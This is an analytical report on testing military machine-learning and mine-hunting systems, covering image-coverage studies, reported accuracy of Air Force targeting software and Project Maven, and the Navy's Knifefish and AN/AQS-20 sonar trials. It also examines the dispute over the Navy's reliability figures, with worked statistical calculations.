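This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the targeted method. The team tested each network on the northern images left over after it had moved some into training. The targeted method took the images expected to be hardest out of the test, while the random method took out a mixture. If the network would have got all 157 of the targeted images wrong, removing them from a test of 10,000 would raise its score by about 1.5 points even if it learned nothing from them. The targeted method beat random selection by 1 or 2 points. A fair comparison would have tested both methods on the same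 fixed set of images.

### Whether missing combinations predict errors

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) tested the prediction directly on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. The four properties used to describe each image were which digit it shows, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of similar images computed by a second network. The table separates test images whose pairs of property values all appeared in training from those with at least one missing pair.

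| Rotation | Missing share of pairs | Accuracy, all images | No pair missing | A pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.07 | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 0.05 | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 0.10 | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 0.07 | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 0.07 | 20% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 0.09 | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every rotation, the network did much worse on images with a missing pair. At 60 degrees and beyond, it did no better than guessing on those images. The method is therefore good at picking out the harder images within a set.

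It was much worse at predicting the network's accuracy on the whole set. The missing share was nearly the same at 15 degrees and at 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. The network also misread half of the 45-degree images whose pairs were all in the training data. Cody and colleagues did find a steady relationship with accuracy when they reversed the comparison and counted combinations in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones. That share rose from 0.04 to 0.28 as accuracy fell. It is an odd quantity to rely on, because it would also rise if the test contained fewer kinds of image, all of them familiar.

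Cody and colleagues present their results as a refutation of critics who had argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural images, and the gap between the last two columns is evidence for their view. But the result depends on which properties are included. Without the computed map region, the relationship between coverage and errors disappeared, because the amount of ink and the presence of a loop hardly change when a digit is rotated. The team knew that rotation was the problem and added a property that responds to it, but testers facing an unfamiliar theater may not know what to add. The method also needs the correct label for each image, since the digit is one of the properties, so it can help plan a test but cannot flag a risky image in flight.

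The missing share also depends on how the analyst bins the properties. If MSTAR's 15 and 17 degrees count as different angles, every combination of vehicle and angle in the standard test is missing from training and the share is 1, but it drops to 0 if both angles go in one bin. Networks score 99 percent on the test regardless of the binning. Neither count would reveal the shared background unless the analyst had listed background as a property.

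Shaya's last experiment, which used radar images of vehicles, offers stronger evidence that a missing combination can do harm. Most vehicle types had training images at the test angle, but a few did not. When those few were tested 45 degrees from their nearest training angle, the network recognized them 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had training images at the test angle. Adding test-angle images of the other types made these few harder to recognize, because the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen at that angle.

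The overall score can rise at the same time. Suppose that four of 40 types lack images at the test angle and score 9 percent, while the other 36 score 85 percent. The average is 77 percent, far higher than before anyone added images, even though the software now rarely recognizes the four. These could be the enemy's newest vehicles, which are the most likely to be missing from an image library.

### Reported accuracy of military software

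Publicly available performance figures for military target-recognition software come mainly from officials' remarks and press reports, which don't describe how the tests were designed. The best-known account comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his description of an experimental program for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. The program performed well under ideal conditions but failed badly after what the article calls a subtle change, which involved the sensor's angle.

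Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time. As quoted in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021), he called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Such a drop in accuracy is plausible, given the size of the drop in the ATRNet-STAR tests when the angle changed. The overconfidence may be the more serious fault in use, because an operator who sees a low confidence figure can at least check the image. A test that compared reported confidence with results, as AdaptSAPS does, would have exposed it.

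The published account does not give the number of images or define a correct answer, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the 25 percent figure is. Retellings have also made the result sound more like combat experience than it was. Military Times later described it as accuracy "in real conditions", whereas Defense One called it a test of an experimental program.

The figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite images, are similarly hard to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Bloomberg later reported, according to the Kyiv Independent, that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 percent and fell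 to 30 percent in snow.

Telling a vehicle from a building is easier than identifying a tank, so the two sets of figures do not show that Maven got worse. The fall from 60 to 30 percent is more informative because it concerns one kind of target and one change in the weather. It is consistent with the radar experiments, where a new background was among the most damaging changes. But the report does not give soldiers' accuracy at identifying tanks in snow. Soldiers would probably do worse in snow too, and without that figure a commander cannot tell how much of the drop is due to the software and how much to the images.

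## Sea trials of mine recognition: Knifefish and the AN/AQS-20 sonar

A sonar image of a mine also shows the seabed around it, so mine-recognition software can come to depend on familiar ground, as the radar programs did. Images of unfamiliar ground are harder to collect at sea, because testers have to lay mine-shaped targets, record exactly where each one lies and send a sonar over them, which limits them to a few places.

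Mine hunters first detect an object in the sonar data, then classify it as mine-like or harmless, and then identify whether it is a mine, often by taking a closer look. They also need its position and depth so that another system can find it again and destroy it.

Public records cover sea trials of two Navy mine-hunting systems. Knifefish is an undersea vehicle that searches on its own, and the AN/AQS-20 is a sonar towed by another craft. The Navy planned to use both from the Littoral Combat Ship, a fast coastal warship that stays outside a minefield while unmanned craft search it. In its public summaries, DOT&E describes the tests and assesses their coverage, but it does not document a formal designed experiment for either system.

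### The 2016 audit of Knifefish

Knifefish carries a low-frequency sonar meant to find mines lying on the seabed or buried in it. After each mission, a crew recovers the vehicle and machine-learning software processes the recorded data. The Navy wanted Knifefish to replace the trained dolphins and sea lions that find mines on the ocean floor. The main requirement was that the vehicle detect, classify and identify bottom and buried mines in a single pass.

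By March 2016, after almost five years of development, Knifefish had not demonstrated this. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Navy Surface Mine Countermeasure Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (Knifefish)* (2016) reported that the program office rated the mine-hunting capability as high risk. The office had also cut developmental testing from 21 months to 9 and operational testing from 12 months to 9, which left less time to fix any design problem before the next test. DOT&E had called even the original schedule very aggressive when it approved the test plan in 2012.

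The auditors recommended that the Navy either confirm that Knifefish was still the right solution and fund it accordingly, or cancel it and put the remaining $751.5 million to better use. Cancelling it would probably have saved less than that, because the Navy would still have needed some way to find buried mines.

The Navy disputed most of the findings. The commander of the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) attributed the shorter tests to budget cuts, including one that halved the program's funding in fiscal 2012. He said the program had listed single-pass identification as a risk because it was a new capability that would change how the Navy hunted mines. He also argued that early tests are supposed to find faults and that the program was on track for a production decision in August 2017.

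The auditors were right to doubt the schedule. The operational test then planned for late 2016 took place in May 2019, and the Navy approved production that August, two years late. The compressed testing may not have caused the delay, since the budget cuts could have slowed the program under any test plan.

### Twelve missions off Boston

In the operational assessment of May 2019, trained Navy operators ran 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbor, six in each of two areas. The Navy's operational test force had accredited the targets as stand-ins for foreign mines. Some were moored, some lay on the bottom and some were buried. On the last mission in each area, the operators launched a second vehicle nearby to check that the two vehicles did not interfere with each other.

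In *Knifefish UUV*, an entry in its fiscal 2019 annual report, DOT&E judges the test adequate for its objectives but lists large gaps in what it covered. The entry does not give the planned factor levels, so the table compares the test's coverage with the Navy's intended uses. The seabed description comes from the Navy's announcement of the production decision, carried in ASDNews' *US Navy's Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019).

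| Condition | Intended use | Covered off Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Coastal waters throughout the world | Two areas, similar to those where developers had trained and tuned the software |
| Mine position | Moored, on the bottom, buried | All three |
| Burial depth | Buried mines, with no depth given in public | Too little to assess fully how depth affects performance |
| Mine type | Naval mines in general | A few types, which developers had also used |
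| Clutter | "High-clutter environments" | No data on telling mines from harmless objects |

DOT&E therefore could not assess how Knifefish would perform in new environments, against other mines or among clutter. These are serious gaps for software that learns from examples. Sonar software may lose less accuracy in new environments than Shaya's radar networks did, but a test on familiar seabeds with familiar mines could not show how much it would lose.

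Without data on clutter, any detection rate from the test is also hard to interpret, because software that marked every object on the seabed as a mine would have found all the mines it passed over. DOT&E put the detailed results in a classified report in January 2020, so the public does not know how many of the targets Knifefish detected.

DOT&E stated publicly that Knifefish needed further development to be operationally effective and suitable. The vehicle exceeded its availability requirement but missed its reliability requirement. Hardware failures ended two sorties early, and faults in the analysis station's hardware and software delayed the processing of sonar data. Such delays matter more for Knifefish than for a sonar that operators watch live, because nobody learns what the vehicle has found until the analysis is done.

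### How much two environments can establish

A simple calculation shows how little a test in two places can establish about all the others. It is an illustration, not an estimate for Knifefish, whose detection results are secret. Suppose that testers pick environments at random from all those where the Navy might hunt mines, and that a system either succeeds or fails in each one. If it fails in a share f of all environments, the chance that it succeeds in every one of n randomly chosen environments is (1 − f)^n. The 90 percent upper bound on f is the value at which this chance drops to 10 percent:

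f = 1 − 0.1^(1/n)

For two environments, this is 1 minus the square root of 0.1, or about 68 percent. A system that fails in two-thirds of the world's mine-hunting areas would pass both tests about one time in nine.

| Environments tested, all successes | Upper bound on the share where the system fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 11 | 19% |
| 22 | 10% |

The testers need 11 successes to bring the bound below 20 percent. If the system fails in one environment, they need 18 environments in total to do so.

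More missions in the same two areas would give a more precise detection rate for those areas, but the number of environments would still be two. An analyst who treated 12 successful missions as 12 separate environments would get a bound of 17 percent instead of 68 percent. The 17 percent bound would be correct only if conditions differed as much between two missions in one area as between two areas picked at random.

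Even 68 percent would be too favorable for a test like the one off Boston, because nobody chose the areas at random. They resembled the places where developers had tuned the software, so success there would be weaker evidence that it would work on an unfamiliar seabed than success in two randomly chosen places.

Instead of choosing areas at random, the Navy could widen a test with a designed experiment. It would pick areas that differ in sediment, clutter and water depth, and estimate the effect of each factor. Eight areas would cover every combination of two levels of these three factors. Engineers would probably learn more from them than from eight random areas, since the results could show why the system fails. But predictions for a new area would depend on having picked the right factors, and a seabed could be difficult for a reason nobody had listed.

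### Production and retrofit of Knifefish

The Navy approved low-rate production three months after the assessment, according to NAVSEA's *US Navy’s Knifefish UUV Program Achieves Milestone C* (2019). It then ordered five systems, with two vehicles each, for $44.6 million, according to General Dynamics, the contractor, in *Knifefish UUV 2019 Testing* (2019). DOT&E reported that the Navy planned to upgrade and test Knifefish in steps before its initial operational test and introduction to the fleet, and recommended that these tests include environments where nobody had yet assessed the system.

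The upgrade cost more than the original order. GovConWire's *GDMS Books $73M Navy Contract to Retrofit Knifefish UUV to Block I* (2021) reports a $72.8 million contract for retrofits and engineering support, due by April 2023. The contract covered all five systems, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Knifefish UUV 2019 Testing* (2021). The auditors had warned in 2016 that early production vehicles might need costly retrofits. The Navy was buying vehicles whose first configuration it already expected to change, though it could reply that it had always meant to improve the system in stages.

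DOT&E's *FY20 Navy Programs* describes two of the upgraded Knifefish vehicles as the "buried minehunting" part of the Littoral Combat Ship's mine-countermeasures package. By March 2026, the component list in DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* no longer included Knifefish or any other module for buried mines, either in use or in development. DOT&E did not explain the change or mention an initial operational test of Knifefish.

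### A search rate with no limit on false alarms

The AN/AQS-20 has a longer test history, and false alarms are a large part of it. Its towed body carries several sonar arrays that scan to the sides, ahead and through the surrounding water. On the AQS-20A, crews could replace one array with a laser imaging device to identify mines on the bottom in shallow water. The sonar and the unmanned, partly submerged vehicle that towed it made up the Remote Minehunting System. After each mission, operators reviewed the recorded data and marked the objects that looked like mines, so the test results reflect their skill as well as the sonar and its software.

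During an operational assessment of the Remote Mine-hunting System in August 2006, the testers were unsure where some of their own mine shapes lay, so they could not score recognition. A contact some distance from a target's recorded position might be a false alarm, or a correct detection of a target that was not at that position. DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)* judged the test adequate because its main objectives concerned reliability, but reported that the office could not determine how well the system located and classified mines.

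DOT&E also found two gaps in the requirements. They set a search level, meaning the confidence that the system had located all the expected mines, and a search rate, but did not state the conditions under which the system had to meet both. Because a faster search generally finds fewer mines, the two figures mean little unless they apply under the same conditions. The requirements also set no maximum for false classification density, the number of harmless objects wrongly marked as mine-like per unit of area searched. DOT&E warned that the system could meet its requirements while marking so many harmless objects that a commander would avoid safe water.

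In a hypothetical example, two sonars each search 10 square miles in four hours, and someone then spends half an hour checking each false contact.

| Invented example | Sonar A | Sonar B |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate, in square miles per hour | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| False contacts per square mile | 1 | 10 |
| False contacts to check | 10 | 100 |
| Time to search and check | 9 hours | 54 hours |
| Square miles finished per hour | 1.1 | 0.19 |

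Both sonars would meet a requirement of 2 square miles per hour, but the job takes six times as long with sonar B. A commander who skips the checks to save time has to use scarce mine-destroying weapons on rocks and debris, or keep ships out of the area.

Eight years later, the search-rate requirement still had this gap. DOT&E's *FY14 Navy Programs* noted that it set no limit on false alarms and left out the time spent on planning, travel to and from the area, operators' analysis, follow-up of false contacts and recovery from breakdowns. The report concluded that the system could meet all of its most important requirements and still not support the ship's mine-hunting mission. The Navy and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which approves requirements across the services, had approved the latest version of the document that March.

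By then the Navy had a limit on false classifications for the sonar, but the search-rate requirement did not include it, so the system could still meet that requirement while making too many false classifications. Even with this loophole, the system never met all its main requirements, because the towing vehicle broke down far too often to meet the one for reliability.

### Detection results for the AQS-20A

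In tests completed in late 2013, the AQS-20A exceeded the Navy's limits for false classifications and for errors in contact depth in all its operating modes. It also had trouble meeting the requirement for detection and classification in shallow water. In deep water, the vehicle had difficulty guiding the sonar back over objects on the bottom for identification. DOT&E's public summary gives neither the limits nor the measured values, so outsiders cannot tell how far the sonar fell short.

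Operators made the depth problem worse. In shallow water, they frequently marked moored mines, which float on a cable above the seabed, as objects on the bottom. A crew sent to destroy such a mine would start looking at the wrong depth, even if its position on the chart was correct. The Navy considered adding search passes to settle such doubts, but these would have slowed mine clearance further.

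In autumn 2014, the Navy tested the sonar together with its mine-destroying weapon in a developmental test aboard USS Independence. Crews could not complete realistic missions from search to clearance without help from testers who knew where the targets were. Some mines that the sonar had correctly detected dropped off the contact list and were never passed to the team responsible for destroying them. As a hypothetical example, if a sonar detected 90 percent of mines and the list kept 80 percent of those, the weapon could be used against only 72 percent of the mines.

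DOT&E's *FY15 Navy Programs* describes the opposite error in the following summer's trials. Repeated passes sometimes produced several contacts for a single mine, and the software that should have merged them passed them on as separate objects. In most of these cases, the crew made further attack runs on a mine it had already destroyed.

To reduce false alarms, the Navy had crews search the same area several times and discard contacts that did not reappear. This "pruning" works best on contacts that appear on only some passes. Suppose, in another invented case, that a false contact appears on 30 percent of passes, a mine appears on 80 percent, and the passes are independent. Keeping only contacts seen on both of two passes would leave 9 percent of the false contacts but only 64 percent of the mines. Adding a third pass and keeping contacts seen on at least two would leave 22 percent of the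 false contacts and 90 percent of the mines. Repeated searches would not eliminate a rock that looks like a mine on every pass.

DOT&E's findings fit this pattern. Pruning brought false classifications within the Navy's limit under some conditions but hardly reduced them under others. In the 2014 trial, far more false contacts remained in the water column after several passes than the Navy had predicted. Even where pruning worked, it took time that the Navy had not counted, because its estimates of how fast the ship could clear an area assumed a single pass.

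Part of the location error may have come from the sonar trailing to the right of its towing vehicle, a problem the Navy disclosed in 2015 and engineers measured in a towing basin the next year. NAVSEA confirmed that the offset reduced the sonar's ability to determine the positions of mine-like objects. However, a sideways offset alone would not explain the errors in depth.

### Planned and completed tests of the AQS-20A

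The Navy expected an improved version, the AQS-20B, to correct these faults before the ship's operational test. It began testing the new sonar in December 2014, decided a month later that it was not mature enough, and went back to the AQS-20A. The switch interrupted tests meant to fill gaps in the data. DOT&E's *Report on the Test and Evaluation Master Plan for Littoral Combat Ship* (2015) lists the data still missing in February 2015, and the office's annual report covers events through the end of the summer trials.

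| Condition or task | What the Navy planned or needed | What it had by late 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic missions run from shore | A combined developmental and operational test of the new sonar | Suspended in January 2015, then finished in March with the old sonar |
| Mines moored near the surface | A test with fleet equipment and fleet operators | In February, only a test with a substitute ship and expert analysts, and still no proof that one pass was enough |
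| Mines moored near the bottom in deep water | Detection and classification in one pass | Not demonstrated |
| Stealthy bottom mines | Detection and classification in one pass | Not demonstrated |
| Objects in murky water | Reliable identification | Operators had difficulty in a 2012 assessment |
| Finding bottom objects again in deeper water | A fix for a problem found in 2008 | Fix installed, but with too little testing to judge it |

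The near-surface test mattered because a helicopter-carried laser meant to find those mines could not detect them as deep as required. The Navy hoped the sonar would reach high enough to cover the depths the laser missed. Using expert analysts was a reasonable way to check whether the sonar recorded the mines at all. However, it could not show whether ordinary operators would notice them, and operator error was already one of the known problems.

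The Navy went into the 2015 trials with what DOT&E called "known limitations outside the most benign conditions". It agreed that the towing vehicles failed too often but maintained that the mine-hunting system and the ship's package could still accomplish their missions. DOT&E disagreed, mainly because breakdowns had made mine hunting much slower than the Navy had planned. The detection results also weakened the Navy's case. A system that works in good conditions can still be useful, but an enemy laying mines would have good reason to choose murky water, a cluttered bottom or a type of mine that the sonar had not been shown to detect.

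### The AQS-20C

The Navy hoped the AQS-20C would improve classification, reduce false alarms and give more accurate positions. In 2015, the Navy expected it to enter operational testing in fiscal 2018. The sonar completed developmental testing in February 2019, after 12 missions at different depths and in several operating modes on four ranges near Panama City, Florida. Shephard Media's *US Navy’s AN/AQS-20C completes developmental testing* gives these details but no detection or false-alarm rates. A crewed test vessel carried out the missions, so they did not test the sonar with the unmanned boat that now tows it.

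The initial operational test of the AN/AQS-20X began in August 2022, with some events run from shore and others from the Littoral Combat Ship. DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* reports that some events did not follow the approved plan and that the Navy needed to add testing. DOT&E also recommended that the Navy fix all the software failures seen in the test and then retest the sonar under realistic conditions. It did not describe the failures, and it planned to publish its findings on effectiveness in a classified report after the Navy completed the remaining cybersecurity evaluation.

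The Navy gave a more favorable account. In March 2023 it declared the sonar ready for initial use (NAVSEA, *Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability of Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*, 2023). According to ExecutiveGov (2023), NAVSEA said that the systems and sensors had passed operational testing aboard USS Cincinnati. That is hard to reconcile with DOT&E's description of a test that was still incomplete and had partly departed from its plan. The Navy may have meant that the systems had passed the events it considered necessary for the declaration, which it can make without a finding by DOT&E.

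The Navy authorized full-rate production of the sonar and its boat in fiscal 2023. By March 2026 it had told DOT&E that it did not intend to finish testing the wider mine-countermeasures package, although it was still improving communications range, endurance, operating depth and the analysis of recorded data. In Naval News' *Update on the U.S. Navy’s Littoral Combat Ship Mine Countermeasures Mission Package*, Captain Scott Hattaway, who directs a Navy mine-warfare division, said, "I'm not saying we got it right," and added that the Navy was the first to put such a package into service.

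RTX, the parent company of the sonar's maker, advertises automated recognition of a full spectrum of mines in deep and shallow water. RTX's *Minehunting sonar* also advertises coverage from the sea floor to near the surface in a single pass. The earlier AQS-20A had failed to demonstrate these abilities. The newer sonar has different arrays and may well perform better, but neither DOT&E's public entries nor the Navy's announcements give the detection rates, depth errors or false classification densities needed to show whether it does.

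In Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), Ethan Connell, an outside analyst at George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, said that during tests in clear water off Southern California, the package's detection systems reported both more and fewer mines than were present. The Navy did not respond to a request for comment. Both errors can occur in the same test, since a system may miss some mines and mark harmless objects as mines. The article does not give the counts or say whether the sonar, the helicopter's laser or both made the errors, so it does not establish how well the AQS-20C works. Mike Sparks, a retired captain who once commanded a minesweeper, said in the same article that he had started out skeptical of the new equipment but now expected it to succeed.

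The Navy has continued to buy AQS-20 equipment while trying alternatives. In late 2025, Northrop Grumman towed its competing AQS-24 sonar behind the Navy's unmanned boat off Panama City, 45 days after signing a contract. ASDNews' *NGC's AN/AQS-24 Minehunting Solution Rapidly Demonstrated for the US Navy* (2025) presents this as a successful demonstration that the sonar and boat could work together, but that doesn't show how many mines the sonar can find. *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* (Ceder, 2026) reported in October that BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems had won prizes in a challenge to modernize mine countermeasures.

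A month later, the Navy ordered two new remote mine-hunting modules from a subsidiary of Thales for $53.9 million, with options that could bring the total to about $196 million. According to Naval Today's *US Navy selects Thales for next-gen mine-hunting systems* (2026), the design includes AI-assisted target recognition and a towed sonar that views objects from several angles to reduce false targets. The article does not say whether the modules will replace the AQS-20C or whether the contract sets a maximum rate of false targets.

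## Failure data from the Remote Minehunting System and the unmanned minesweeper

The Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, a diesel craft built by Lockheed Martin that weighed more than 7 tons, towed the AQS-20A sonar, which could search for mines only while the vehicle kept running. For several years the Navy reported large gains in the vehicle's reliability, while DOT&E analyzed the test data and found hardly any. DOT&E published operating hours and failure counts for the vehicle's last year of testing, so readers can check much of the dispute. The hours come from developmental tests, and neither side describes a formal designed experiment to find which conditions made the vehicle fail.

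### Two failure rates from one test

The Navy required the vehicle to average 75 hours between operational mission failures. The system missed its reliability or availability requirements in a 2007 initial operational test, which the Navy stopped early. In 2010 the program's costs triggered a review under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to justify keeping a program whose unit cost has grown far beyond plan. The Pentagon kept the program but ordered that the vehicle be made more reliable, and the Navy planned three rounds of upgrades.

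| Vehicle version and data | Navy's figure (hours) | DOT&E's figure (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, at the 2010 review | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2, June 2013 | 213.7 | None published |
| 4.2, tests in autumn 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0, partial results in mid-2015 | 39 | 25.0 |

After two rounds of upgrades, the Navy reported 213.7 hours and decided it did not need the third round. It then ran more tests from shore that autumn and reported 192.5 hours. DOT&E calculated 31.3 hours from the same tests.

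The Navy's rules for counting hours and failures both raised the mean time between failures. The Navy counted time that operators spent reviewing sonar recordings after a mission, when the vehicle was out of the water and not running. It also left out several critical failures that would have stopped a real mission. DOT&E had objected to similar rules in the contractor's tests earlier in 2013. Those rules also let crews do extra maintenance if they finished within two hours, and did not require the vehicle to work under a realistic load. DOT&E estimated that they had at least doubled the contractor's result.

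Suppose a vehicle spends 120 hours in the water and has four mission failures, for an average of 30 hours between failures. If the analyst also counts 80 hours of data review and excuses three of the failures, the average rises to 200 hours. The extra hours alone would have raised it only to 50. DOT&E's public entries do not give the hours and failures behind the 192.5 and 31.3 figures, so outsiders cannot tell which practice mattered more in the real case.

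Deciding which failures count always takes some judgment. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), measures of operational reliability generally include only failures critical to the mission, which leaves room to argue about what is critical. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) lists missing or disputed scoring procedures among the reasons programs end up with unreliable equipment.

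The Navy concluded that the vehicle had met the 2010 review's reliability target using a definition of the measure from the reliability program that followed the review. That definition did not measure how long the vehicle would run at sea before something stopped it, which a commander needs to know when planning a mission. DOT&E's figure of 31.3 was not especially strict, since it counted only failures that the ship's crew could not have fully repaired on board.

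The disagreement soon affected production and testing. In December 2013 the Navy proposed a new plan for buying vehicles, and DOT&E opposed it, partly because the proposed reliability measure would not ensure that the vehicles were suitable for service. DOT&E also refused to approve an operational assessment planned for early 2014. It said that the vehicle the Navy wanted to test was not the one it meant to field, and that the assessment would have delayed the upgrades needed for a realistic test.

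### Failure counts from 2014 and 2015

The next version, 6.0, had structural and radio changes that let it work with the Littoral Combat Ship. DOT&E published failure data for version 6.0 by test phase, with 80 percent confidence intervals. The figures for the whole system include failures of the sonar and other equipment.

| Test phase | Operating hours | Vehicle failures | System failures | Vehicle: hours between failures | System: hours between failures |
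|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the ship, September–October 2014 | 139.0 | 3 | 6 | 46.3 (20.8–126.1) | 23.2 (13.2–44.1) |
| From shore, January–March 2015 | 163.4 | 7 | 8 | 23.3 (13.9–42.0) | 20.4 (12.6–35.1) |
| From the ship, April–August 2015 | 265.7 | 15 | 17 | 17.7 (12.5–25.8) | 15.6 (11.3–22.2) |
| Total | 568.1 | 25 | 31 | 22.7 (17.4–30.1) | 18.3 (14.4–23.6) |

The estimate for the vehicle is 568.1 / 25 = 22.7 hours. To get the interval, assume that failures occur at a constant rate and that the test ends after a set time. If T is the number of hours and n the number of failures, then

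lower limit = 2T / χ²(0.90; 2n + 2)

upper limit = 2T / χ²(0.10; 2n)

Here χ²(p; k) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom falls below with probability p. With 25 failures, the first formula uses 52 degrees of freedom, which gives a chi-square value of 65.4, and the second uses 50, which gives 37.7. Since 2T is 1,136.2, the limits are 1,136.2 / 65.4 = 17.4 hours and 1,136.2 / 37.7 = 30.1 hours.

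The 75-hour requirement is far above this interval. A vehicle that just met it would average about 7.6 failures in 568 hours and would have 25 or more in only about one such test in two million. The interval's lower limit would exceed 75 hours only if the vehicle had failed no more than three times.

The data give no evidence that the vehicle had improved, because DOT&E's figure for the old version, 21.8 hours, is well inside the new interval. They do not rule out improvement either, since the interval also includes 30 hours, which would be a gain of more than a third but still less than half the requirement. Even the Navy's estimate for version 6.0, 39 hours, was lower than the 44.4 hours it had reported before the upgrades began.

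The vehicle's mean time between failures fell from 46.3 hours to 17.7 over the three phases, but the first figure rests on only three failures, so the fall may not mean the vehicle got worse. If the failure rate had been the same in both ship-based phases, there would have been about a 9 percent chance of three or fewer of their 18 failures occurring in the first. With so few failures, the estimates also depend heavily on how each one is scored. DOT&E first reported 34.6 hours for the autumn 2014 phase, which would fit four failures in about 139 hours. The later table lists three failures, which gives 46.3 hours, so a change in the status of one failure would explain the whole difference.

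A constant failure rate means that a vehicle is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its twentieth. Real vehicles follow this only roughly. DOT&E noted that control-surface actuators were failing at an accelerated rate, and a badly repaired fault can produce several failures close together. Such clustering would make the true uncertainty wider than the interval, but the clustering would have to be extreme to make 25 failures in 568 hours compatible with a requirement of 75 hours between failures.

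Under the same assumption, the chance of completing a mission of t hours without a mission failure is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. For a 24-hour mission, this chance is about 35 percent if M is 22.7 hours and 73 percent if M is the required 75 hours. The confidence interval for M gives a range of 25 to 45 percent around the first figure. At the Navy's 213.7 hours, the chance would have been 89 percent. A planner relying on the Navy's figure would have expected to lose about one mission in nine to breakdowns, while the 22.7-hour figure implies a loss of about two in three.

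### The 2015 technical evaluation

The last and longest phase in the table covers the preparations for the technical evaluation of the mine-countermeasures package aboard USS Independence, and the evaluation itself. The evaluation was a rehearsal for the initial operational test. The Navy had planned to finish by June 2015 but needed until the end of August because the ship, the vehicles and other equipment kept failing.

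In 58 days at sea, the ship launched a vehicle 24 times and recovered one 18 times. In the other six cases, a support craft towed the vehicle to port. DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, warned that a ship in a real minefield would probably not have such help (Defense News, *Official*, 2015). The vehicles brought back at least some of the expected data from 15 of the 24 launches (63 percent).

The failure rate predicts a similar share. The vehicles spent 226 hours away from the ship during the evaluation, an average of 9.4 hours per launch. With 17.7 hours between failures, the formula gives a 59 percent chance of completing a sortie of that length without a failure. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a vehicle can collect some data before it fails, but they are close enough to suggest that the failure rate was a reasonable guide to mission outcomes.

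Only 94 of the 226 hours went to minehunting, an average of 5 hours a week for a ship with four vehicles available. That was less than a tenth of the pace in the Navy's mission profile for one ship. DOT&E calculated that, at the demonstrated pace, the Navy would have needed all the vehicles it planned to buy for 24 mine packages to search the area it had expected one ship to search.

Each package had two vehicles, and the Navy regarded one as a spare. A spare helps most when the two fail independently and the crew can repair one while using the other. In the evaluation, both vehicles aboard at the start of a trip were out of action together six times. All four vehicles in the Navy's inventory were out of action together three times, for a total of 19 days. The ship averaged three and a half days at sea before it lost the use of the system, had to call for outside repairs or returned to port.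 Over six months of preparation and testing, maintenance staff on shore worked more than 4,000 hours to support about 108 hours of minehunting.

Some problems began with the radio link between ship and vehicle. Once, the crew lost contact during a launch and could not finish the launch or get the vehicle back into the mission bay, so the ship returned to port with the vehicle hanging from its crane. Another time, the crew lost the short-range link and tried to recover a vehicle using the long-range one. The attempt damaged the vehicle so badly that the contractor needed months to repair it. Only one of the four vehicles was still working at the end of the evaluation, and an inspection then found that its sonar tow cable was inoperable.

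### Replies from the Navy and Lockheed Martin

In a memo of August 3, 2015, Gilmore told the Pentagon's acquisition chief that the system's reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago". Defense News reported that the memo detailed 41 failures. The final table has only 31 for the whole system, so DOT&E presumably did not score every fault in the memo as a mission failure. Defense News' *Independent Board Reviewing LCS Minehunting System* (2015) says Gilmore wanted the Navy's reliability estimates withheld from Congress until the program had clear and meaningful reliability goals. USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015) reported that Senators John McCain and Jack Reed soon cited the memo's own estimates, 18.8 hours for the system and 25.0 for the vehicle, in a letter to defense officials.

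The Navy answered that it was buying more spares, adding technicians and improving training and inspections. It had also identified upgrades, such as better hydraulic actuators, that it could not install before the test. It still held that the system could carry out its missions, but DOT&E rejected this view because operations had been so slow.

The two sides still disagreed sharply when they testified at the same Senate hearing in December 2016. Speaking for the Navy, Stackley and Rowden (2016), in *The Littoral Combat Ship*, said that the package had met most of its test requirements for sustained area coverage, although the vehicle had significant reliability problems. Gilmore (2016), in *The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Program*, said that even in the best conditions the package would deliver less than half of what the Navy required of this first version. Neither statement gives the coverage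 rates, and the Navy's "test requirements" may have been easier than the ones Gilmore meant. Gilmore's account is more consistent with the ship's 5 hours of minehunting a week.

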